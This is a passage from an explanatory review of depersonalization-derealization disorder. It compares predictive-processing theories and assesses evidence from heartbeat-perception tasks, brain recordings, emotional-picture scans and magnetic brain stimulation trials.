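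Saini and colleagues describe the model as very simplified and meant only to illustrate a possible mechanism. It leaves out what would trigger the arousal in a real person, and they assume that the situation seems inescapable. A real person would have to learn this, perhaps as a child abused by a caregiver they depended on, and then wrongly apply it to harmless situations such as a partner's touch. The model also leaves out seeking help, which they think might be crucial in preventing or treating the disorder.

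The agent unsurprisingly dissociates, since no other response available to it has any effect. The falling threshold is more interesting because it follows from a simple rule about habit. But that result depends on the agent having only bad episodes. Under the same rule, each time a person got through arousal without dissociating, their ordinary responses would grow stronger, which might keep the threshold up. In the simulation, the trouble also begins with a flood of bodily signals, almost the opposite of a simulated body that sends too few.

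The agent has no feelings, so the simulation cannot show that silencing bodily signals makes a self feel unreal. Saini and colleagues instead argue that if the brain silenced many bodily channels at once, higher thought and conscious experience would no longer include the body, and the person would no longer feel that they experienced the world through it. They place the silencing in the anterior insula, under the control of the prefrontal cortex, and suggest that the posterior insula still registers the body normally. They think this is why patients know that the detachment isn't real.

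### Missing feelings, lost control and too much attention

Other theorists accept much of this picture but put the fault elsewhere. The philosopher Philip Gerrans started from the finding by Michal and colleagues that patients judge their own heartbeats as accurately as healthy people do. If emotion were simply the perception of bodily changes, people whose emotions had faded should perceive their bodies poorly. In *All the Self We Need*, Gerrans (2015) proposes that DPDR affects only the anterior insula, which represents what the body's state means for the person. This region is underactive because part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits it. The posterior insula works normally, so patients can still sense their bodies. Climbing stairs and having a heated argument can raise blood pressure by the same amount, but only the argument feels personal. On his account, a patient still registers the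 rise but no longer feels that it matters.

Gerrans argues that depersonalization arises when the brain keeps predicting feelings that do not come, rather than from a lack of feeling alone. People are not disturbed to feel nothing for a stranger, because they never expected to feel anything, but a new mother who feels nothing for her baby may be devastated. In DPDR, each missing feeling registers as an error and attracts attention. Attention usually makes a faint signal clearer, but here there is no signal, so the patient only notices the emptiness more. Anxious people find it especially hard to shift their attention elsewhere. This explains how a person can be numb and distressed at once. One patient he quotes said, "I don't have any emotions—it makes me so unhappy."

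The main difficulty for this view is that predictions are supposed to adapt. Someone who has felt numb for ten years has had plenty of time to stop expecting feelings. Gerrans replies that these predictions come from low-level mechanisms that people cannot revise by thinking. He compares DPDR to the Capgras delusion, in which a familiar face fails to produce the usual warmth and the person concludes that an impostor has replaced their relative. But under predictive coding, the brain also corrects its low-level predictions without deliberate thought, so he still needs to explain why these persist.

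Deane, Miller and Wilkinson argue in *Losing Ourselves* (2020) that the sense of self depends on control. Their theory builds on allostasis, in which the brain meets the body's needs before they become urgent, such as by prompting a person to eat before their blood sugar drops too far. To choose such actions, the brain must estimate how well its actions work, and Deane and colleagues propose that this estimate is the core of the feeling of being someone. Good and bad feelings track how quickly errors are shrinking compared with what the brain expected. For example, a violinist struggling with a hard piece feels frustrated and turns to an easier one, and the errors start to shrink again.

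Sometimes, as under torture, a person cannot reduce their pain by changing tasks or by thinking about it differently. Deane and colleagues suggest that the person's confidence in their own control then falls at one level after another, from "I can't stop this" to something like "nothing I do affects what happens to me". When no action seems likely to help, the brain stops producing the feelings that normally guide action, and the sense of self is lost along with them. *Consciousness in active inference* restates the idea as a global loss of precision in the brain's plans for action. It proposes that patients say the world looks flat because nothing in it prompts them to act.

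Deane and colleagues think their account improves on those of Seth and colleagues and of Gerrans, which they say explain why people lose the sense of self but not why the loss is so unpleasant. Experienced meditators also report losing their sense of self, and many value it. Deane and colleagues explain the difference by how much control the person has. Someone who practises watching an itch without scratching it learns to give the itch less importance and gains control over their reactions. A person with depersonalization has lost control, including the ability to stop wanting what they cannot have. The contrast is neat, but the criticism seems unfair to Gerrans, who does attribute the distress to the absence of expected feelings.

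Deane and colleagues' theory may also predict more disability than some people with DPDR have. If someone's brain had lost all confidence in its own actions, that person should give up. Deane and colleagues describe depression as a milder version of this loss, and people with severe depression do sometimes give up. But some people with DPDR keep working and meeting other people's expectations while feeling like robots, so they seem to have kept most of their control without feeling it.

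*I overthink—Therefore I am not* (Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues, 2022) attributes DPDR to too much attention to the self. A healthy brain turns down sensations from the person's own movements, which is why people can't tickle themselves. This lets someone running to catch a ball watch the ball without paying attention to their legs. The paper compares the self to a clean window, which people look through without seeing it. It proposes that in DPDR the brain fails to turn these sensations down, so the self becomes noticeable, like a cracked window.

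Depersonalization may begin when life becomes highly unpredictable, for example after a fatal car crash or a frightening experience with drugs. On this account, the person tries to regain control by monitoring their own body and thoughts. But the feeling of being in control depends on not having to monitor them, so the effort makes things worse. People start to experience themselves both as the one who acts and as the one who watches. A similar problem may lead people with schizophrenia to believe that someone else controls their actions. People with depersonalization-derealization disorder know that they control their own actions but don't feel that they do.

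This account fits patients' tendency to check on themselves obsessively, but its mechanism is harder to pin down. Ciaunica and colleagues describe the brain as giving too much weight both to its existing beliefs about the self and to signals from inside the body. These two changes have opposite effects in the formula for combining predictions and signals. Both could be true at different levels of the hierarchy, but the paper leaves the mathematics to later work.

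Saini and colleagues consider the overthinking account compatible with their own. A person whose body signals alarm that nothing around them explains might try to think the alarm away. The overthinking would then result from the same conflict that leads to silencing.

### How to tell the theories apart

The table illustrates some of the differences with a heart-rate example. In each row, the predicted rate is 70 and the sensed rate is 120.

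| Account | Variance of prediction | Variance of signal | Estimated rate | Variance of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy comparison | 25 | 25 | 95 | 12.5 |
| Vague prediction, as in Seth and colleagues | 225 | 25 | 115 | 22.5 |
| Silenced signal, as in Saini and colleagues | 25 | 225 | 75 | 22.5 |
| Signal not turned down, as in Ciaunica and colleagues | 25 | 2.8 | 115 | 2.5 |

This stretches the last account a little, since it deals mostly with touch and movement, but it shows that two different faults can produce the same estimate of 115, one with great uncertainty and the other with very little. The accounts of Gerrans and of Deane and colleagues do not fit in the table, because on both the brain could estimate the heart rate accurately. The fault comes later, in what the estimate means to the person or in what they can do about it.

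Behaviour alone is therefore unlikely to settle the matter. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated forager unrelated to DPDR. The forager moves around a small grid to satisfy hunger and thirst, and because drinking means going underwater, it also has to watch its oxygen. It dies if it runs out of food, water or oxygen. The researchers helped it either by making the signal for its most urgent need more precise, at the expense of the other signals, or by increasing its preference for food or water as it grew hungrier or thirstier.

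On the original 11 maps, the unaided forager survived 56 percent of the available time. More precise signals raised this to 83 percent and stronger preferences to 67 percent, though the second gain could have been chance. Both together raised it to 94 percent. On 72 further maps, each kind of help improved average survival. Longer survival alone did not show which kind of help a forager had received, but measurements from inside the program did. Precise signals mainly reduced the forager's uncertainty about its own body, whereas stronger preferences kept its needs further from the lethal limit.

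Researchers who study patients also have to measure or change the inner quantities. Seth and colleagues proposed making healthy people's bodily predictions vaguer, for instance by first showing them emotionally ambiguous pictures or giving them a drug that acts on dopamine in the anterior insula. Their theory predicts that this would weaken the sense of presence and produce abnormal activity there, whereas increasing only the prediction errors should produce anxiety. They admit that damage to the insula does not always cause dissociation, and suggest that depersonalization may require an intact insula to generate the vague predictions. If so, studies of brain damage would be a poor test of the theory.

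Gatus and colleagues propose a virtual reality experiment in which volunteers watch a virtual body whose chest moves slightly later than their own. The delay would gradually increase. Concentrating on the mistimed view should make it harder for the brain to predict the real sensations of breathing. If the theory is right, derealization should come first and depersonalization later. A comparison group who paid attention to their actual breathing should be less affected.

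An experiment on control could separate the accounts of Deane and colleagues and Saini and colleagues. Researchers could give two groups the same unpleasant arousal and let only one group stop it. Both accounts would predict more depersonalization in the group that could not, but their predictions should differ for people who have had the disorder for years. In Saini and colleagues' simulation, the perceived lack of escape matters most in the early episodes, before habit takes over, so giving control back to chronic patients might do little at first. It should help more if the sense of self depends directly on felt control, as Deane and colleagues propose.

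Training people to notice their bodies would be a more practical test. Saini and colleagues suggest that practice at sensing the body might gradually undo the silencing. But if the problem is excessive self-monitoring, the same practice could make patients worse.

The theories also imply different results when patients try to sense their own heartbeat. Ciaunica and colleagues expect patients to be more sensitive and more accurate than other people, while Gerrans expects them to be normal. Silencing is harder to turn into a prediction because it spares the posterior insula, and it is unclear how much a person needs the anterior insula to notice a heartbeat. Brain recordings could avoid that problem. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a small response, called the heartbeat-evoked potential, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after each beat. It normally grows when people attend to their heart, which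 many researchers interpret as the brain giving the signal more precision. If patients' brains have silenced the signal, that growth should be weak or missing, however accurately the patients count their heartbeats.

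## Whether patients' bodily signals are weak or merely unused

If weak bodily signals can make a person feel unreal, patients who feel unreal might have weak signals. The weakness could arise in the heart and other organs, or in the nerves and brainstem that relay their signals. Either would resemble a simulated body that sends too little. The signals might also reach the cortex at normal strength but go unused there, which would be a different problem. Nearly all the research on patients concerns the heartbeat, because an electrocardiogram shows exactly when each beat occurs, which researchers can compare with what the person feels.

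### Two ways to test whether people feel their heartbeat

In the heartbeat counting task, which Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981, a person sits still and silently counts their heartbeats between two signals, without feeling for a pulse. Researchers score each interval and average the results:

score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

A perfect count scores 1. Someone whose heart beats 60 times scores 0.70 if they count 42 beats, and also if they count 78.

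In the heartbeat discrimination task, the person hears a series of tones and judges whether they are in time with their heart. In half of the trials, each tone comes shortly after a beat, when most people are supposed to feel it. In the other half it comes later. Saying "in time" when the tones are in time is a hit, and saying it when they are late is a false alarm. The score is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

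Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A person who says "in time" on 60 percent of the in-time trials and 40 percent of the late ones has a d′ of about 0.5. Someone who can't tell the difference has a d′ of about 0, even if they say "in time" to everything, because their hit rate and false alarm rate are about equal.

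### Normal scores in people who feel detached

Michal and colleagues expected patients with DPDR to do badly at both tasks. Their 24 patients came from a specialist clinic in Mainz and had had the disorder for about eight years on average. The 26 healthy volunteers were of similar age. All participants counted their heartbeats over seven intervals of 20 to 75 seconds. In the discrimination task, the tones came either 230 or 530 milliseconds after the R wave, the sharp spike on an electrocardiogram just before the heart's main chambers contract. Participants did 10 training trials and then 20 test trials, with 10 tones in each.

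| Measure | Patients | Healthy volunteers | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, 0 to 290 | 142.9 | 5.7 | <0.0001 |
| Heartbeat counting, 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination in training, d′ | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Discrimination in the test, d′ | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| How clearly they felt 18 body parts, 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| How clearly they "felt" their cerebellum and left heart valve, 1 to 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.008 |

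The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups were alike. The patients were much more depersonalized than the volunteers, but their heartbeat scores did not differ reliably. They also reported feeling their toes, shoulders and other body parts about as clearly as the volunteers did. The only bodily measure that separated the groups was a question about feeling the cerebellum, which people cannot feel. Michal and colleagues suggest that patients may attend more to their beliefs about the body than to actual sensations, though the patients' average of 1.3 on that question means that most of them gave the lowest answer.

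Neither heartbeat score was significantly related to the severity of depersonalization, but the study was too small to settle whether a relationship exists. Among patients, the correlation between counting accuracy and the Cambridge score was −0.34, so the more severely affected tended to count less accurately. The correlation for discrimination was 0.18, so they tended to do slightly better on that task. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant.

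The gap in discrimination is also uncertain. Without a bias towards either answer, a person with the patients' average score would be right about 57 percent of the time, and a person with the volunteers' average score about 62 percent. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true gap in scores anywhere from 0.86 in the volunteers' favour to 0.34 in the patients' favour. Michal and colleagues argue that a small deficit could hardly explain overwhelming experiences of detachment. That seems right, but their data don't rule out a fairly large deficit.

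Between training and test, patients' scores fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while volunteers' rose from 0.34 to 0.61. Neither change was significant, but the difference between them was (p = 0.043). Gatus and colleagues mistakenly attribute the drift to the counting task. They conclude that patients can attend to their heartbeat but struggle to keep doing so, which is a reasonable guess. However, Michal and colleagues ran this analysis only after noticing the pattern, and ten training trials give a very noisy score. The same drift would appear if the patients had been lucky in training.

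Healthy volunteers who counted their heartbeats more accurately also said they felt their bodies more clearly, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.14 among patients. Correlations from groups this small can easily differ that much by chance, so the difference is weak evidence for the common interpretation that patients fail to connect sensation with self-perception.

### A patient who lost track of his heartbeat

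Sedeño, Couto and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite result with a single patient in *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* JM was a 23-year-old man with DPDR whose hands sometimes seemed to grow or shrink and whose body seemed to float. He and five healthy men tapped a key in time with heartbeats. They first followed recorded heartbeats, then tried twice to follow their own. Next they heard their own heartbeat live through headphones, and finally they tried twice more without it.

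JM tapped as accurately as the others whenever he could hear a heartbeat, but did significantly worse without the sound in three of the four attempts, so slow reactions were not the problem. A tap scored only if it fell within a set window around a beat, but the window was too wide to make this a much stricter test than counting heartbeats. For a heart beating 65 times a minute, it ran from an eighth of a second before each beat to three quarters of a second after it, which is about 95 percent of the time between beats. Someone who tapped at roughly the right speed would have scored well without feeling any heartbeats, so JM may only have misjudged his heart rate.

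The researchers also scanned the men's brains while they listened to the scanner, let their minds wander, and attended to their breathing and heartbeat. They measured how closely activity in 116 brain regions rose and fell together. JM's regions were less closely linked than the other men's when he attended to his body. The gap was smaller when he listened to the scanner and slightly reversed when his mind wandered. Measures of network efficiency differed only during attention to the body, when the insula was among the regions with weaker local links. This fits a difficulty with using bodily signals, though most of the differences in network organisation appeared at only some of the settings the researchers tried.

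JM's empathy was altered too. He and five healthy men watched short animations in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt them by accident, or did something harmless. JM felt less sadness and discomfort than the other men about deliberate harm but more about the harmless scenes, and he often misjudged whether the actions in the harmless scenes were deliberate. His emotions were therefore not simply numbed, and he had neither complained of numbness nor scored far from normal for emotional numbing on the Cambridge scale. Sedeño and colleagues suggest that people understand others' feelings partly through their own bodily states, so poor sensing of the body would weaken empathy.

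JM's result cannot outweigh those of the 24 patients in Michal and colleagues' study. Scores in that study varied widely within both groups, and some of the patients presumably did as badly as he did. JM also had two anxiety disorders, although his scores for current anxiety and depression were similar to those of the other men.

### How far to trust the heartbeat tasks

The counting task is seriously flawed because people can do well without feeling a single beat. Someone who knows that their pulse is usually about 70 and judges that a minute has passed can answer 70. Michal and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of beats, which permits this kind of guessing. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* reports an average counting score of 0.69 in one experiment, the same as the patients' in Mainz. People who overestimated their heart rate tended to score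 higher. This makes sense if people often guess, because most undercount, so a higher guess is closer to the true count.

The score also depends on the instructions. The same research found lower scores with a newer version of the task. The Parkinson's disease study *From Inner Sense to Outer Action* describes this version as asking people to report only the beats they feel, without guessing. According to *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations*, a meta-analysis also found that people who are good at counting heartbeats tend to be good at counting things they see.

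The discrimination task prevents this kind of guessing but can miss people who do feel their hearts. In *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) had people turn a dial in a phone app until a series of tones seemed to match their heartbeat. A person who repeatedly chose the same timing was evidently feeling something. Only 55 of 381 people (about 14 percent) did this, and 43 of them consistently chose a particular delay after the beat.

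Adams and colleagues then compared those 43 delays with the ones that discrimination tasks use. Depending on how finely people can judge timing, between 53.5 and 97.7 percent of the 43 felt their heartbeat at a moment that matched neither the "in time" nor the "late" tones. If these people followed the instructions strictly, they would answer "late" every time and score as if they felt nothing. The researchers measured the pulse at the finger, so their figures do not transfer exactly to studies that use an electrocardiogram. They also did not give the same people both tasks. But earlier studies had also found that people differ widely in when they feel their heartbeat.

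If 14 percent is anywhere near typical, only three or four people in each of Michal and colleagues' groups could reliably feel their heart at rest, and the study would mostly have compared patients and volunteers who could not feel their heartbeat. Another bad sign is that people's scores on the study's two tasks were only weakly correlated (0.21 across both groups, not significant).

Equal scores could mean that patients guess as well as anyone else, so the result is weak evidence that they sense their bodies normally. This is a problem for Gerrans's account, which builds on that result.

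### Brain responses that need no guessing

The heartbeat-evoked potential, the brain's response to each heartbeat, avoids the problem of guessing because the person does not have to report anything. Schulz, Köster and colleagues (2015), in *Altered patterns of heartbeat-evoked potentials in depersonalization/derealization disorder*, recorded it in 23 patients and 24 healthy people at rest and during a heartbeat perception task. The responses were about the same size in the two groups. They grew when healthy people attended to their hearts, but not when patients did (p = 0.031 for the difference).

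The similar size suggests that signals from the heart reach patients' cortex at about normal strength. Interoceptive silencing predicts the missing growth, and Saini and colleagues cite the finding as support. Gatus and colleagues interpret it as a failure to adjust precision, which would leave the brain's vague predictions about the body uncorrected.

Another possible explanation is that people with DPDR, who often monitor themselves obsessively, already attend to their bodies when researchers ask them to rest, which would leave little room for the response to grow. But then their responses at rest should have been larger than other people's, and Schulz and colleagues found no overall difference in size.

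It is also unclear how reliably the response grows in healthy people. *I sync, therefore I am*, a review of how brain and body activity synchronize, reports that the later part of the response grows with attention to the body. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* reviews mixed results. Electrodes inside the skull picked up larger responses when people counted their own heartbeats than when they listened to recorded ones. But in a study using scalp electrodes, the response in one late period was larger when people attended to noise than when they attended to their heart. If the normal effect can reverse depending on when and where researchers measure it, its absence in 23 patients is harder to interpret.

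The startle response tests an earlier stage, in the brainstem. The size of a healthy person's flinch at a sudden loud noise depends on when in the heartbeat the noise comes. Each beat stretches the pressure sensors in the arteries, and their signals briefly dampen the reflex. In *Cardiac modulation of startle is altered in depersonalization-/derealization disorder*, Schulz, Matthey and colleagues (2016) played 105-decibel bursts of noise at six points, from 0 to 500 milliseconds after the R wave. The 23 healthy people flinched less at 100 and 300 milliseconds than at 0 and 400. The timing made no difference in the 22 patients.

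This is the best evidence that the signals themselves are weak. Flinching requires neither attention nor knowledge of one's heart rate, and the brainstem produces the reflex before the cortex could disregard the signals. If the brainstem receives or processes the pressure signals poorly, the fault starts well below the anterior insula, where Saini and colleagues locate the silencing. But the cortex also sends signals down to the brainstem and might weaken the effect from above. Schulz and colleagues offer two explanations, that the brainstem processes the signals abnormally or that patients have higher sympathetic tone, meaning more activity in the nerves that prepare the body for action.

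The earlier study gives some support for higher sympathetic tone. Patients' saliva contained almost twice as much alpha-amylase, an enzyme that rises with sympathetic activity, as other people's, but their heart rate, heart rate variability and cortisol did not differ significantly. Owens, David and colleagues (2015), in *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, put 14 patients and 16 other people through physical and emotional challenges and reported abnormal responses of the heart and blood vessels. The body's signals may therefore be somewhat unusual in DPDR, but that does not make them faint, and a more activated body would if anything send stronger signals.

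### Beyond the heart

Patients might sense their heartbeat normally but other organs poorly. Research suggests this can happen in functional neurological disorder, in which people have seizures or trouble moving that structural damage does not explain. Millman, Short and colleagues (2023), in *Interoception in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures*, found no difference in heartbeat accuracy between 17 patients and 17 healthy people. But *Respiratory sensitivity is reduced in functional neurological disorder* reports that patients were less sensitive than healthy people in a breathing test, and that the least sensitive had the most bodily symptoms of dissociation. The disorder is not DPDR, and the two studies tested different people. Still, they show that a normal heartbeat score is little evidence of normal sensitivity to breathing, so it would be worth giving people with DPDR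 a breathing test.

Questionnaires give more consistent results than performance tests. *Dissociative experiences and self-reported interoceptive traits in maladaptive daydreamers* summarises studies in which people with more dissociation usually reported trusting their bodily sensations less. *Self-portrait of a Stranger (2025)* also links self-reports of inner sensations to symptoms of depersonalization. This partly restates the symptom, since someone who feels detached from their body will probably say that they don't trust it. In *Confrontation with others' emotions changes bodily resonance differently*, however, people with high and low levels of depersonalization gave similar answers about most aspects of body awareness. The exception was that the high group found it harder to ignore pain or discomfort, whereas faint bodily signals should make discomfort easier to ignore.

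### Weak input or weak use

The evidence slightly favours the view that patients receive normal bodily signals but make weak use of them. The heartbeat-evoked potentials support this most directly, since patients showed the response but it did not grow with attention. JM's brain scans also support it. The heartbeat tasks add little evidence either way. The startle study is the main reason for doubt, and a few more results like it would shift the balance towards a fault in transmission.

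All of this evidence comes from small samples. The two studies by Schulz and colleagues share several authors with Michal and colleagues' study, and some patients may have taken part in more than one, so the three are not independent. None followed people over time, so they cannot show whether poor use of bodily signals causes depersonalization or whether years of feeling detached teach people to stop attending to their bodies. Testing people before and after they recover might help to separate these possibilities.

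If patients' brains receive normal bodily signals but fail to use them, a simulated body that sent too little signal would have to cause depersonalization in a different way. An emulated brain might learn that its bodily signals were uninformative and stop relying on them. This inference comes from the theories, and no experiment on these patients tests it.

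## How emotions go numb

According to an influential theory of DPDR, a brain that receives normal bodily signals but makes little use of them may be suppressing them through the circuits that normally keep emotions under control. Sierra and Berrios proposed the theory in 1998, building on Geschwind's older suggestion that the cortex can become disconnected from the brain's emotional regions. Sierra and David published a later version in 2011.

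### The inhibition model

The 1998 version starts with the amygdala, which responds to threats. As Murphy describes the sequence, an excited amygdala stimulates the brain's arousal systems, and the right prefrontal cortex becomes overactive and then inhibits the emotional regions. Feelings fade, and the sympathetic nerves fire less, which weakens the responses of the heart and sweat glands. Attention stays high, so the model predicts someone who is both watchful and numb. This fits patients who feel little but monitor themselves constantly.

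In Sierra and David's version, as Saini and colleagues summarise it, the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, controls the anterior insula too strongly. Both the silencing account and Gerrans's account of missing feelings rely on this pathway.

Healthy people also seem to suppress emotions this way, as when a nurse has to hold down disgust while dressing a bad burn. Experiments on deliberate emotional control have repeatedly found activity in the same part of the right prefrontal cortex. On this theory, people with DPDR have the same ability, but it works involuntarily and doesn't switch off.

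Post-traumatic stress disorder offers a parallel. When most patients with the disorder recall their trauma, their hearts speed up, the amygdala becomes more active and the prefrontal cortex becomes less active. Murphy reports that in patients who also dissociate, the heart slows, prefrontal activity rises and amygdala activity falls.

An emulated brain would inherit this circuit. But as in the silencing simulation, the numbness begins with too much arousal rather than too little bodily input. If an emulated person went numb this way, their brain would also send weaker commands to the simulated body. Even a well-built body would then return flatter signals, so engineers might blame the body for a fault that began in the brain.

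### Unpleasant pictures in the scanner

In 2001 Phillips and colleagues scanned patients with DPDR and comparison groups while they looked at disgusting and neutral pictures. The disgusting pictures produced less activity in the patients' insula, amygdala and higher visual areas than in healthy people's. A lower right region of the patients' prefrontal cortex responded instead. The patients' insula did respond to neutral pictures, which suggests that the region still worked but something suppressed its response to unpleasant ones.

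A year later, a team led by Sierra measured skin conductance, which rises with bodily arousal because sympathetic nerves open the sweat glands in the fingertips and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. People can't easily fake this response. Patients responded less to unpleasant pictures than healthy people did, and later, but they responded faster to a sudden clap and to their own sigh. The model predicts this combination of numbness and alertness.

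*Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* (Medford, Sierra and colleagues, 2016) combined the two methods and followed patients through treatment. The researchers scanned 14 patients, who had been ill for an average of 15 years, and 25 healthy volunteers. Participants saw each picture for six seconds, in blocks of five that alternated between unpleasant and neutral. To make sure they were looking, they pressed a button to indicate whether each scene was indoors or outdoors.

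Patients then took lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that psychiatrists also use for DPDR, at up to 400 milligrams a day. Two patients left because they did not want medication, one stopped because of nausea, and one felt completely cured and saw no need to come back. The researchers rescanned the other ten about six months after their first scan. Five of them had improved by at least 30 percent on a version of the Cambridge scale that measures current symptoms.

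| Comparison during unpleasant pictures | Anterior insula | Right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients before treatment and volunteers | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Higher in patients (p = 0.037) | Lower in patients on 5 of 9 measures |
| Improved and unimproved patients after treatment | Higher in improved patients, left side (p = 0.013) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
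| Improved patients before and after treatment | No reliable change | No reliable change | Fell (p = 0.013) | No reliable change |

Phillips and colleagues found the patients' unusual response in the ventrolateral region, the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. The dorsolateral region lies above it. The skin conductance measurements include responses to neutral pictures as well as unpleasant ones.

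Medford and colleagues conclude that a "re-awakened" insula accompanies recovery, relying largely on which regions responded within each group. The anterior insula responded to unpleasant pictures in volunteers and improved patients but not in untreated patients. The ventrolateral region responded in untreated and unimproved patients but not in improved ones. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because a region can pass the threshold for significance in one group and just miss it in another without the groups really differing. When the researchers compared patients with volunteers directly, neither the insula nor the ventrolateral region differed reliably.

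The insula result has another problem. The healthy volunteers responded to unpleasant pictures in a small cluster of the right insula, while their left insula responded more to neutral pictures. The improved patients responded to unpleasant pictures in the left insula, so their brains had not simply returned to the healthy pattern.

Findings from the dorsolateral region support the model better. This region was more active in patients than in volunteers, and activity at almost the same spot fell in patients who recovered. The largest difference was in the visual cortex, which responded less to unpleasant pictures in patients. Emotional regions normally boost visual processing of whatever matters to a person, and this boost grew in the patients who improved.

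### Low arousal or numbed emotion

The skin conductance data are less specific than the model predicts. Patients were lower on all nine measures, although four of the differences fell just short of significance. If the researchers had applied a standard correction for nine tests, only two results would have remained significant, both for neutral pictures. Like the volunteers, patients showed more fluctuations during the first unpleasant block than during the first neutral one, so their skin still responded differently to the two kinds of picture, though at a lower level of activity. Four of the 14 patients barely responded during the whole session.

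Medford and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was not limited to emotional pictures. Older research also points to low arousal in general. In the 1960s, researchers found that psychiatric patients with depersonalization had lower resting blood flow through the forearm than other psychiatric patients. Others recorded people whose skin conductance went nearly flat during episodes of depersonalization but not between them. But Schulz and colleagues found raised levels of a stress enzyme in patients' saliva, which suggests an active sympathetic nervous system. These findings may conflict because patients differ, or because sweat glands and salivary glands respond differently.

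Skin conductance did not recover in the patients who felt better. If one mechanism dampens both feeling and bodily arousal, the two should return together. Medford and colleagues suggest that arousal is among the last things to return to normal, and point out that four of the five improved patients still scored above the cut-off for DPDR. With groups of five, the study could also have missed a real change. Or people may be able to regain feeling without much change in bodily arousal, which would weaken the case for blaming an emulation's numbness on its simulated body.

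### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation can test whether the prefrontal cortex controls the emotional regions, because it changes cortical activity directly. A coil held against the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses, which induce small currents in the cortex beneath. Slow pulses, about one a second, usually make the area less excitable, and fast ones, 5 to 20 a second, usually make it more excitable. But Orrù, Bertelloni and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting temporal parietal junction for assessing and treating disembodiment phenomena*, warn that responses vary a great deal and that some people respond in the opposite way.

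If the prefrontal cortex suppresses feeling, slow pulses of brain stimulation there should ease symptoms and fast pulses should cause them. The results below come mostly from two reviews, one by Orrù and colleagues and the other by Zheng, Song and colleagues (2022), *Potential Targets for Noninvasive Brain Stimulation on Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*. The temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, helps produce the sense of being located in one's own body.

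| Site | Pulses | People treated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal, 1999 | 1 Hz | 1 patient | Symptoms eased |
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal, 2004 | 20 Hz | 1 patient, also depressed | Cambridge score fell from 175 to 126 |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal | 1 Hz, then a switch to 10 Hz | 1 patient, also depressed | Score fell from 149 to 132 at 1 Hz, then to 48 |
| Right ventrolateral prefrontal, one session, 2014 | 1 Hz | 8 patients | 5 improved by at least 25% |
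| Right temporo-parietal junction, one session, 2014 | 1 Hz | 9 patients | 5 improved by at least 25% |
| Right temporo-parietal junction, three weeks, 2011 | 1 Hz | 12 patients | 6 improved by at least 25% |
| Right ventrolateral prefrontal, up to 20 sessions, 2016 | 1 Hz | 7 patients | 6 improved by at least 25% |
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal, 2015 | Fast | 1 patient with depression | Depersonalization symptoms appeared |

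The last row gives the evidence that exciting the prefrontal cortex can bring on symptoms, which comes from one woman whose depression had not responded to treatment. The 2004 patient received the same kind of stimulation in the same region and improved. Saini and colleagues cite that case as evidence for inhibition, but Zheng and colleagues report that its pulses were fast. The third patient in the table also improved most on fast pulses. The case studies conflict on which kind of stimulation helps.

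The 2014 experiment is the most informative. It included 20 healthy people as well as the 17 patients, and randomly assigned each person a stimulation site. Patients' symptoms eased after stimulation at either site, so the relief did not depend on targeting the prefrontal cortex. Skin conductance rose only in the prefrontal group, as the model predicts. But with eight patients in that group, the published statistic is significant only on a one-sided test, and their skin did not respond more strongly to individual events.

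Two years later, Jay, Nestler and colleagues (2016), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in the treatment of depersonalization*, gave seven patients repeated sessions of magnetic stimulation. They used each patient's brain scan to aim the coil at the region Phillips and colleagues had identified. Each 15-minute session delivered 900 pulses. Depersonalization scores fell by 44 percent on average, but individual reductions ranged from 2 to 84 percent. Most patients who responded did so within six sessions.

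One of the seven was a 40-year-old man whose depersonalization had begun with panic attacks and eventually replaced them. After the first session he felt "noticeably more awake", and his hearing later seemed clearer and his appetite stronger. On a train home, strangers' faces looked threatening to him, and for a while his drinking changed as he tried to calm himself. This fits the idea that the numbness had been suppressing fear. His score fell by 84 percent, the largest improvement in the series.

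None of these studies used sham stimulation, in which a coil clicks and feels similar without stimulating the brain. The patients knew they were getting an experimental treatment, and some had waited decades for one. Medford and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both argue that people with DPDR respond little to placebos. But their evidence comes largely from drug trials, and a brain-guided magnetic coil is a more impressive placebo than a pill.

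Only two sham-controlled trials appear to have been registered. The New York State Psychiatric Institute's *Treatment of Depersonalization Disorder With Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (rTMS)* was withdrawn. The other, Centre Hospitalier St Anne's *Depersonalization Disorder*, enrolled 81 people and compared active with sham stimulation over 15 daily sessions. It is complete, but the hospital does not seem to have published results. The trial targeted the right angular gyrus, near the temporo-parietal junction, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence about prefrontal inhibition.

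No trial of stimulation for DPDR seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, a review from August 2026, cites only Jay and colleagues' seven patients as evidence on stimulation.

### Depression, anxiety and the direction of cause

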